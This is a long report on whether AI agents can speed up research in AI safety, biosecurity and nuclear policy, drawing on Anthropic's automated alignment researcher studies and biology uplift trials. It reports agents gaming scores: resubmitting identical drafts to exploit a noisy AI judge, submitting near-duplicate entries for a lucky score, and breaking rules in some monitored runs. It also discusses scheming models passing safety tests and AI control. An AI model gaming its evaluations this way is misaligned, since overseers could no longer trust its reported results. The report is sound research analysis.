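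Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. Accidentally making the statement too weak would be worse, since Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong thing.

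According to Xena, OpenAI's release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals.

Checking what a formal proof establishes can take minutes or months. One of OpenAI's results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for error. Another company, Axiom, recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem in algebra. To be sure of what Axiom has proved, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author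 had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the theorem's exceptional cases.

The small group of researchers who prove theorems about safe systems could use Lean. But their theorems depend on words like "honest" and "harmful", which have no standard mathematical definitions. An agent might quickly prove that a system is honest under some definition, but the researchers could then spend a year arguing about whether the definition was good. David Africa reports a similar view, that AI will speed up theoretical computer science less than it speeds up machine-learning experiments because the step from a real problem to an abstract one is hard to verify.

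In most other technical safety work, software can test whether the code works, but not whether an experiment was worth running or what its result implies about a more capable model. Only a small part of safety research therefore has a check as reliable as a proof checker, and even there someone has to decide whether the theorem covers the property that matters.

### Scores for ten research areas

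Jan Wehner tried to forecast which areas of AI research would be easiest to speed up with AI. The forecast covers five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable or cheaper. Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors and took a weighted average.

The two factors with the most weight were the quality of feedback (2.5) and how much a shortage of labour, rather than of computing, holds the area back (2.5). The next two were whether the work needs engineering more than insight (1.5) and the length of its tasks (1). The other three were companies' incentive to automate the work (0.5), the risk that a hostile AI would sabotage it (0.4) and the amount of data available for training (0.2).

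| Research area | Kind | Feedback quality | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that lets models act as agents | Capabilities | 7.50 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 9.12 | 7.09 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.00 | 6.22 |
| Later stages of training | Capabilities | 7.38 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.62 | 5.93 |
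| AI control, or limiting the harm that a hostile AI could do | Safety | 4.38 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 5.53 |
| Methods for the first stage of training | Capabilities | 7.50 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight, or using AI to help people judge AI's work | Safety | 3.88 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.38 | 4.04 |

Safety research averages 5.21 and capabilities research 6.45. Almost the whole gap comes from feedback quality. Without that factor, and with the other weights unchanged, the averages would be 5.94 and 6.02. Wehner thinks safety research is mostly short of labour, while capabilities research is more often short of computing. Without that judgement, the gap would be much larger. His view is encouraging for a funder who wants to buy AI labour for safety.

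These scores are mostly one person's impressions. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and scored each area after skimming papers and AI-written reports about it. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also gave scores, and Wehner combined the two sets in a ratio of five parts personal judgement to three parts model ratings. Wehner also chose the weights. Small differences in the table probably mean nothing, and Wehner asked readers to take the conclusions lightly.

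One commenter thought Wehner had underestimated the trouble long tasks will cause for capabilities research. Suppose AI systems can already do most tasks that take a week. To find out whether a new system is better, a developer must either give it harder tasks and wait a long time for the results, or find a quicker measure. Many safety experiments would still take only minutes or hours.

The commenter later decided that this objection was really about feedback quality, which has more weight in the overall score than task length. If every capabilities area got the lowest possible score for task length, capabilities would still be ahead, at about 5.9. A fall of a little over four points in the capabilities scores for feedback quality would close the gap. Such a large fall seems unlikely, because the commenter agreed that some capabilities work, such as making training more efficient, wouldn't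 have the problem.

None of the safety areas Wehner scored got even 4.5 for feedback, which is evidence against the idea that safety research generally has good feedback, though Wehner didn't compare AI safety with biosecurity or nuclear policy. The scores also give some support to Hobbhahn's preference for monitoring, which is part of AI control. Another commenter on the forecast noted that control researchers can use many mediocre examples of sabotage, while mediocre ideas for training a better model are of little use.

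### Convincing research that is wrong

Poor feedback could cause harm as well as waste money. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued that automated alignment research could mislead a company into releasing a dangerous system. They argued that honest mistakes by the agents doing the research would be enough to cause this, even if the agents weren't scheming, or covertly pursuing aims of their own.

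In one possible plan, each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. At the end of each round, the company needs a good estimate of the probability that the new system isn't scheming. Producing this estimate involves tasks that are hard to supervise, because they have no clear test of success and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. For instance, researchers can't directly measure how a very capable system would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results.

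They must also combine the evidence, which can go badly wrong if the tests share a mistaken assumption. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. A safe model would be certain to pass each of ten tests, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the model passes all ten and the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten tests rest on the same mistaken assumption, which would let a scheming model pass every one. The chance that it is scheming is then about one in six. Another thousand tests based on that assumption would leave it at about one in six, even if a funder could buy them cheaply.

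Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to remove only the errors that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and a large volume of work pressures reviewers to hurry. The withdrawn mathematics papers were a mild example of connected errors, since one wrong sign invalidated three papers.

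Carlsmith's essay probably has the best answer to this. Much alignment research is ordinary empirical science, and researchers can use AI to do a great deal of it. Some of that work could test methods for judging AI's output, for example by planting errors in research and seeing which methods find them. Better methods would help people evaluate conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend such experiments, but they doubt that existing methods can handle connected evidence, and nobody has yet shown that those methods can.

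Another reply, from a commenter on a summary of the paper, is that people will know research done by AI is unreliable and trust it less. A company might have millions of AI-written papers and change its mind only as much as it would for thousands of human ones. That makes a disastrous mistake less likely, but it also means that most of the AI labour a funder bought would have little effect on anybody's decisions. *Automation collapse* concludes that if researchers validate automated alignment work by testing it, people will still have to do about as much work to assure safety as they would for methods that humans designed.

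### Tests that are too dangerous to run

Some claims in AI safety have a clear test that is too dangerous to run. Charlie Griffin, also of the UK AI Security Institute, discusses these in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). Researchers often have to choose between evidence that is direct and evidence that is safe to collect. For example, giving a new drug to patients tests it directly, but they may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does in a human body.

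Developers who want an AI system to make money can test it in stages, first having it trade with imaginary money, then with real money, and eventually letting it try to increase the value of a whole company. Each stage is riskier than the one before, but a failure at any of them is usually survivable. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that developers can judge capabilities by something as objective as revenue, and can try again after a failure. But alignment researchers can't give a superintelligent system the opportunity to seize power to see whether it would.

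Researchers can test a method on today's model and expect it to work about as well on a slightly better one, as long as problems appear gradually. A commenter on Griffin's note observes that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, and that the gaps between successive models are shrinking, so researchers don't have to go straight to superintelligence. This approach fails if a model behaves well only until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes the related point that the misaligned models so far have been the easy case, because people could readily verify that they were misaligned.

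Biosecurity and nuclear policy also have tests that are too dangerous to run, such as releasing an engineered pathogen to see whether a warning system detects it, or starting a nuclear crisis to see whether a hotline helps. But biosecurity researchers can study colds and flu, which people catch every year. A respirator or disinfecting lamp that stops those will probably stop some worse diseases too. The other two fields lack a substitute like this, so biosecurity may have better feedback than AI safety on this point. Nuclear policy specialists have a small number of past crises to study, and they can't rerun any of them with a different hotline.

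### Tasks from all three fields

Carlsmith's grades are easier to apply to tasks than to whole fields. The placements below are rough, and most tasks have parts that belong in another column.

| Field | A computer can score it | An experiment can test it | People can only think and argue about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Catching sabotage that researchers have planted in records of an agent's work | Finding out why a model behaves differently when it recognises a test | Deciding whether a new model is safe to release |
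| Biosecurity | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | A trial of germ-killing light in shared rooms | Deciding which future pathogens to prepare for |
| Nuclear policy | Finding missile silos in satellite images | Measuring how crops grow in the cold and dark of a nuclear winter | Designing a treaty that rivals will sign and keep |

Companies that make DNA to order can use software to look for sequences from dangerous organisms. Researchers can test the software on a mixture of dangerous and harmless sequences, counting the dangerous ones it misses and the harmless ones it flags. Agents could attack and improve the software in rounds, as Hobbhahn proposes for AI monitors, and the work would suit AI labour for the same reasons. It would also have the same weakness, because biologists have to decide which sequences count as dangerous, and a high score would not protect against one they had left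 out.

A trial of far-UVC, a germ-killing light, would be easy to check but slow to run. Researchers could put working lamps in some classrooms and dummy lamps in others, then count how many children fell ill. An agent could design the trial beforehand and later analyse the data in an afternoon, and a second analyst could check the calculations almost as quickly. But collecting the data would take a whole winter, and the children would catch many of their colds outside the classroom. A laboratory test of how fast the lamps kill germs would be much quicker, but it wouldn't show how much illness they prevent.

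Software can be trained to find missile silos in satellite images using silos whose locations analysts already know. Working out what a new construction site is for takes more judgement. It could be a silo, a decoy or something civilian, and confirmation may take years or never come. It is harder still to work out what the government that built it intends to do with it. Analysts can turn parts of such questions into predictions that can be checked on a set date, as forecasting contests do, but many of the most important predictions can't be checked soon enough to be useful.

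Even treaty design includes some mathematics. Suppose a treaty covers 100 sites and a cheating government hides weapons at five of them. Inspectors who visit ten sites at random have a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five, and visiting twenty raises that to 68%. An agent could calculate these odds for thousands of inspection schemes, and another program could check every answer. But no program can verify that both governments would accept twenty inspections a year, or still allow them during a crisis.

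Nobody has measured how much of each field's time goes to each kind of task. AI safety probably has the largest share of work that a computer can score, because much of it is done on computers, and nuclear policy probably has the smallest. In all three fields, automating that work may create more work that computers can't score. If an agent finds 200 possible silos overnight, it saves an analyst weeks of looking at photographs, but somebody then has to decide what the 200 sites are and whether they change anything.

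## Experiments with automated AI safety researchers

AI labour is most likely to replace researchers on safety problems where a computer can score the answer. Anthropic tested AI agents on such problems twice in 2026. In April, nine of its automated alignment researchers worked on one open problem, and in August teams of them tried to correct ten known failings in small models. The agents beat human researchers both times, though neither comparison was on equal terms.

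### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April problem is a small version of one that worries many safety researchers. People may soon have to train AI systems that are better than they are at the task, so some of their feedback will be wrong. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues replaced the people with a weak model and asked how much a stronger model could learn from it.

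The weak model, or teacher, had about 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student had 4 billion. For each pair of chatbot answers, the teacher labelled the one it rated better, and it was often wrong. The student was trained on those labels to pick the better answer itself. A student that copies its teacher also copies the mistakes, so the problem is to find a training method that makes the student more accurate than the teacher.

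The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% after learning from the teacher has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, a PGR of 0.75. A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

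Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, the researchers' code, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned a score for any set of predictions. Each also got a vague suggestion of where to start, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight, and then chose its own experiments. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

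Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. It scored 0.68, almost three times the researchers' best result. The agents also succeeded with several approaches the researchers had expected to fail.

The 0.97 probably makes the agents look better than they are. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The two researchers also had far less time, and they spent it adjusting other people's methods instead of inventing new ones. Results on different data are therefore better evidence.

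Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the two best methods performed on two new tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and judging computer code. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the coding result of the researchers' methods. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

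The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system, and the score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The fuller account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78, whereas The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's summary describe it as the most effective one. The researchers tried only one simple way of getting the model to express a preference, and its preferences were too weak for the method to use. A better attempt might have worked. The $18,000 bought a method for two small models, and testing whether it helps with the models people use will cost more.

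### Ten known failings

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on a more practical task, training small models out of bad behaviour. It covered ten kinds of behaviour that existing tests can measure. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a model that showed it, with between 2 and 7 billion parameters.

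The process worked like this:

1. Four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods.
2. Each of the five agents read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked.
3. A monitoring model read the code and blocked any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
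5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result, with the code, where all five agents could see it.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. A typical team tried between 150 and 220 methods.

The researchers measured each failing with three to five benchmarks, or sets of test questions. On each benchmark, a method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, an ordinary average gives 63%, but the geometric mean is only 43%. A method that makes no improvement on any one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. This made it hard for an agent to do well by exploiting the peculiarities of a single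 test.

The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failing hidden from the agents. For all ten failings, the model trained with the agents' top-scoring method did better on the hidden benchmark than the untrained model. The methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The researchers then used Petri, the auditing tool Hobbhahn discussed, to have another AI model invent new situations and try to provoke the bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

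Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered. When one team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, it closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the hidden one. Of the two other benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to choose a varied set of tests before the agents start. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand for every benchmark they considered.

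A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so every method also had to pass a check on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. The check was loose enough that a model could lose roughly 11 points on one of these tests and still pass, according to the fuller results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the original version of the paper. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The revised paper drops "reliably" from its title and describes the models' abilities as largely preserved, which fits the results better.

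Agents in both studies sometimes tried to raise their scores by breaking the rules or exploiting chance, and in August a monitor caught this in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

### Agents against 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, Anthropic paid 28 safety researchers to propose 30 training methods. Each researcher had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failings. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and their proposals covered seven of the failings. Chen and colleagues then turned each idea into code and tested it. The agents saw results and revised their ideas throughout, but the researchers couldn't.

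The table gives the share of the safety gap that the best methods closed. The human results are counted more leniently, because they include ideas that failed the check on general abilities.

| Failing | What the model does wrong | Best agent method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States something under pressure that contradicts its own earlier answer | 82% | 68% |
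| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | none proposed |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
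| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | none proposed |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | none proposed |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failings, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. The human ideas that scored zero weren't necessarily useless, since an idea that improved every benchmark but one would also score zero. Its author might have fixed that with a single revision.

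The results on deception show how much revision could matter. The best human idea and the winning agent method were very similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, which taught the model to correct false statements without contradicting everything it read. A researcher who had seen the first results might well have thought of adding these pairs too.

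Luck also inflates the agents' figures, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The study is good evidence that agents can do the searching, though it can't show that they have better ideas than researchers. That might not matter to a funder, who would mostly be paying for many cheap attempts.

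But more repetition doesn't always make a model safer. The researchers audited four of the agents' methods against prompt injection on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model was rated 8.7, compared with 2.5 after training with a middling method and 2.1 with the winning one. On deception, the middling method did slightly better than the winner. Eight methods are too few to show exactly where the gains stop, but much of the money spent on improving a middling method may have raised its score without making the model much safer.

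### A model stronger than the agents

Training small models is useful practice, but a company needs to make its next large model safe, possibly using agents weaker than that model. To imitate this situation, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8. The copy had received some initial training relevant to alignment, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models. Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 against 156 on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

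Sonnet 5 could create training examples but couldn't change the training method. It tried more than 50 sets of examples in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic calculates that this was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure.

This is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, but the percentages make the two results look slightly closer than they are. Both come from Petri audits of the ten failings that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, whereas Anthropic's normal training also has to deal with many other problems, such as political bias. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive the long further training that companies use to make models better at other tasks. The result suggests that agents could take over part of the work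 of making a large model safe, if people already know which behaviours to look for.

In two longer runs, teams of twelve agents each worked for a week. The first team tried to correct ten failings at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. It found its best method about halfway through, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. The second team worked on a 32-billion-parameter model and closed 22% of the gap. Another of its methods scored 48% but was rejected because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Without a check for such refusals, a funder might have paid for a model that looked much safer because it was less willing to help.

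### How much human direction helps

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether agents need people to suggest a starting point. In the April study, agents given different starting suggestions improved faster and finished with higher scores than agents given none. The undirected agents soon settled on a few similar approaches, although they still reached almost triple the researchers' score of 0.23. In the August study, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own.

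Both results can be true because the human help was different. The April suggestions were vague and meant to make the agents try different things. In August, the agents on a team normally all received the same detailed proposal, which gave them a more specific starting point but didn't make their approaches more varied. Detailed guidance didn't help in April either. During development, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps or started from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

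One August experiment fits this explanation less well. The researchers set seven teams of five agents to work on jailbreaks and gave each agent on a team a different human idea. These teams started with more varied methods than teams without human ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and they did no better. Settling on similar methods probably did little harm because the literature already contained methods that worked well against jailbreaks. In April, the best existing method had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so staying close to familiar approaches was a bigger disadvantage. The April comparison also used only one team of nine for each condition, so some of the difference may have been luck.

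Every team of August agents had human ideas to draw on, because it had the survey of published research even if it didn't receive a new proposal. In a small test on sycophancy without internet access, a team with the survey closed 29% of the gap and one without it closed 21%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Agents may need less new advice from experts because experts have already published so much. If so, agents would be less useful on a problem that nobody has written about.

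The August results suggest that a funder would do more good by paying experts to design the tests than to write proposals. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid, 30 proposals taking eight hours each would cost $36,000. Suggestions as vague as April's might take a few minutes to write, and are worth trying on any problem where the agents keep repeating themselves.

### Research without a reliable score

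Both Anthropic studies gave the agents a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested agents without one. It asked them to answer the central questions from two unpublished papers, so they couldn't look up the answers. People who had worked on those papers, and had spent months thinking about the same questions, then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading AI conference.

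One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personalities that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when data in tables has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. For each question, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which did so well in Anthropic's August study, and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and additional money for computing.

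The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personalities, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". One minor finding in that paper did interest its reviewers.

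The agents were weakest at deciding what to do next. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and one stopped exploring after 5 of its planned 42 hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it, so a larger budget wouldn't have helped.

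Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores weren't close to the standard for acceptance, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with some of them. These results are a poor guide to how long the weakness will last, but they show that the same model can beat experienced researchers at improving a score and fail badly when it has to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

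*automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the research group Arcadia Impact, reports more mixed results. The group gave teams of four to six Claude agents three problems. In the first, the agents had to teach a model to associate sets of concepts without making it less coherent. Their scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all of them had done valuable work. A closer look showed that one agent had submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row to try to get a lucky score.

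The second project had the best result, partly by accident. The agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that would survive later training. The test was too easy, and they almost immediately got the highest possible score. They then built their own harder tests and eventually found a method that worked. The same thing happened when Arcadia reran the experiment with one fewer agent. So agents can sometimes do good research without a useful score, at least when the goal is clear and they can test their own progress.

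The third project went badly. Arcadia asked the agents to gather evidence for the claim that Claude's opinions were spreading to AI safety researchers, and to write a blog post arguing for it. Another AI model scored the drafts, but it gave different scores to identical text. The agents discovered this and began submitting the same draft repeatedly. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. Researchers told the agents to try something new, changed the scoring, and supplied a better draft, but the agents soon went back to resubmitting.

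Arcadia admits that asking for evidence on only one side may have encouraged this behaviour. But a second attempt with a different Claude model failed in the same way, so paying for more copies is unlikely to solve the problem. An unreliable AI judge also won't help with the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

### What an agent-hour costs

Wen and colleagues put the price of an agent-hour at about $22 in April, and Chen and colleagues put it at about $4 in August. The April figure includes AI use and the computing needed for experiments, whereas the August figure covers only AI use, so the work didn't necessarily become five times cheaper. Neither figure includes the time people spent designing the experiments, preparing the tests or checking the results.

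If a person paid $150 an hour, like the researchers in the August study, spends one hour checking each ten hours of an agent's work, the checking adds $15 to the cost of each agent-hour.

| | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| What the price covers | AI use and computing | AI use only |
| Price of an agent-hour | $22 | $4 |
| Price with one hour of checking per ten agent-hours | $37 | $19 |
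| Checking as a share of the total | 41% | 79% |
| Price of a researcher's hour | $150 | $150 |

At this rate, checking April's 800 agent-hours would take 80 hours and cost $12,000, bringing the total to about $30,000. If AI use became free, the August price would fall only from $19 to $15, so a funder would save more from cheaper checking than from cheaper models.

The August price excludes computing. If a suitable chip costs $3 an hour to rent, an agent that keeps one chip busy would cost $7 an hour before checking. In the week-long runs on larger models, each agent had eight chips, which would raise the price to $28 an hour. Computing would then cost six times as much as AI use, even without the extra computing needed to score the results. Safety research on very large models could therefore run into the computing bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure.

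Even the price with checking included can't be compared directly with $150, because an agent-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work. An agent may spend much of the hour waiting for a model to finish training, or try a dozen poor ideas that a good researcher would have ruled out in a few minutes. But it can also work all night and start another experiment as soon as the last one ends. A funder should compare how much agents and researchers each cost to get the same result.

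That comparison favours the agents on the August problems. A team of five agents took an average of 6.4 hours, or 32 agent-hours, to beat the best human idea. At $4 per agent-hour, that cost $128, and checking at the rate above would bring the total to $608. A human proposal that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. The agents also needed computing, as did Anthropic's tests of the researchers' ideas.

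The researchers' and agents' costs were closer in April. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days, their 112 hours would cost $16,800 at the August rate of pay. The agents cost about $18,000, or $30,000 with checking, and recovered four times as much of the gap. But nobody knows what PGR the researchers would have reached with another $13,000 worth of time. On the two questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, the agents never produced an acceptable paper, so their low hourly price didn't matter.

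The value of an agent-hour also determines how much more a fixed staff can produce. In the output formula from the argument for buying AI labour, v is the hours of checking needed for each hour of human work that agents replace. If ten agent-hours replace five hours of a researcher's work and need one hour of checking, v is 0.2 and the staff can produce considerably more. If they replace only one hour and need the same checking, v is 1 and the staff gains nothing, however cheap the agents are.

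One hour of checking for every ten agent-hours is only an assumption, and the right figure probably varies a lot. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than inventing those methods would have taken. Arcadia's experience was less encouraging. Each of its runs lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, in language that became harder to understand as the run went on. With five agents, a run takes 80 agent-hours, which would allow eight hours for checking, or a little over two minutes per submission. Somebody who needs only the winning method can test it thoroughly and ignore most of the other submissions. But if the agents are gathering evidence about whether a model is safe, the discarded results may matter as much as the winner, and two minutes won't be enough to understand each one.

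## Trials of AI assistance in biology

Anthropic's agents could train a small model in half an hour and then see its score, but a biologist may have to keep cells alive for weeks before learning whether an experiment has worked. A funder who wants AI labour for biosecurity therefore needs to know how agents compare with biologists on computer tasks and how much AI helps people with lab work done by hand.

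### Agents and biologists at a computer

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight AI models and a group of biologists the same three tasks. The first was to design short pieces of DNA that would join into a longer one. The second tested the screening that DNA companies apply to orders, and nobody had published a method for doing this. The third was to program a robot that measures and mixes tiny amounts of liquid. Software scored every answer and gave partial credit.

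Each model attempted each task ten times. The biologists had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of programming experience. They had up to five hours per task and couldn't use AI. In total, they worked for 175 hours.

| Task | Biologists' average score | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA | 33% | 70% | 100% |
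| Testing DNA screening | 22% | 39% | 78% |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 51% | 100% |

The scores exclude attempts the models refused. Three models refused the screening task every time and a fourth almost every time, so only four have scores for it. Every model that had a score on a task beat the median biologist on it. The margin was smallest on the screening task, where one model was at the 54th percentile of the experts. The models probably did so much better on the other two tasks because those use methods that are easy to find in published papers and manuals.

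The biologists' scores probably understate their ability. Only 9 to 13 of them completed each task, and they earned $200 for up to five hours, whereas Anthropic paid its safety researchers $150 an hour. Every task was a programming problem, but a biologist designing pieces of DNA would normally use a specialised website or work by hand, and some of the biologists lost marks for faulty code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge all this except the comparison with Anthropic's pay. The agents can clearly replace a biologist who has to write a program, but their advantage over one who works in the usual way may be much smaller.

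The researchers also checked whether code written by AI would work on a real robot. They used o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, and ran the experiment three times. All three runs produced the right DNA without a human programmer, but a person still had to set out the materials, photograph the robot's deck, and tell the model about any error messages.

### Novices at a laboratory bench

The largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was much less encouraging. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of summer 2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. All participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.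 The researchers taught them laboratory safety and how to use AI, but no biology.

Active Site, the research group that ran the trial, wanted to know whether AI would help a beginner do something dangerous, so it had participants attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The only virus they made was harmless. The trial also gives funders evidence about whether AI can make up for a lack of training.

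The main test was whether people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). In a survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

The trial had too few successes to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

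The secondary results suggest that AI helped a little. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the tasks after pipetting into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main test.

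Help with one step can have little effect on the overall result. Suppose 60% of people can grow the cells, but only 30% can do each of the other two tasks. If success at one task doesn't affect the others, 5.4% will complete all three. If AI raises the first figure to 75%, the total rises only to 6.8%, or about one more person in a group of 77. The hardest steps limit the result much as the scarcer input does when the elasticity of substitution is low.

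### Why good test scores didn't help more

Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, wrote for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities before the trial began. Participants could use o3, so a lack of book knowledge in the models can't fully explain the poor results.

One likely reason is that experts write the test questions. They include the relevant details and use the right terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA task, for example, the models often gave people the wrong sequences and materials. AI users first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

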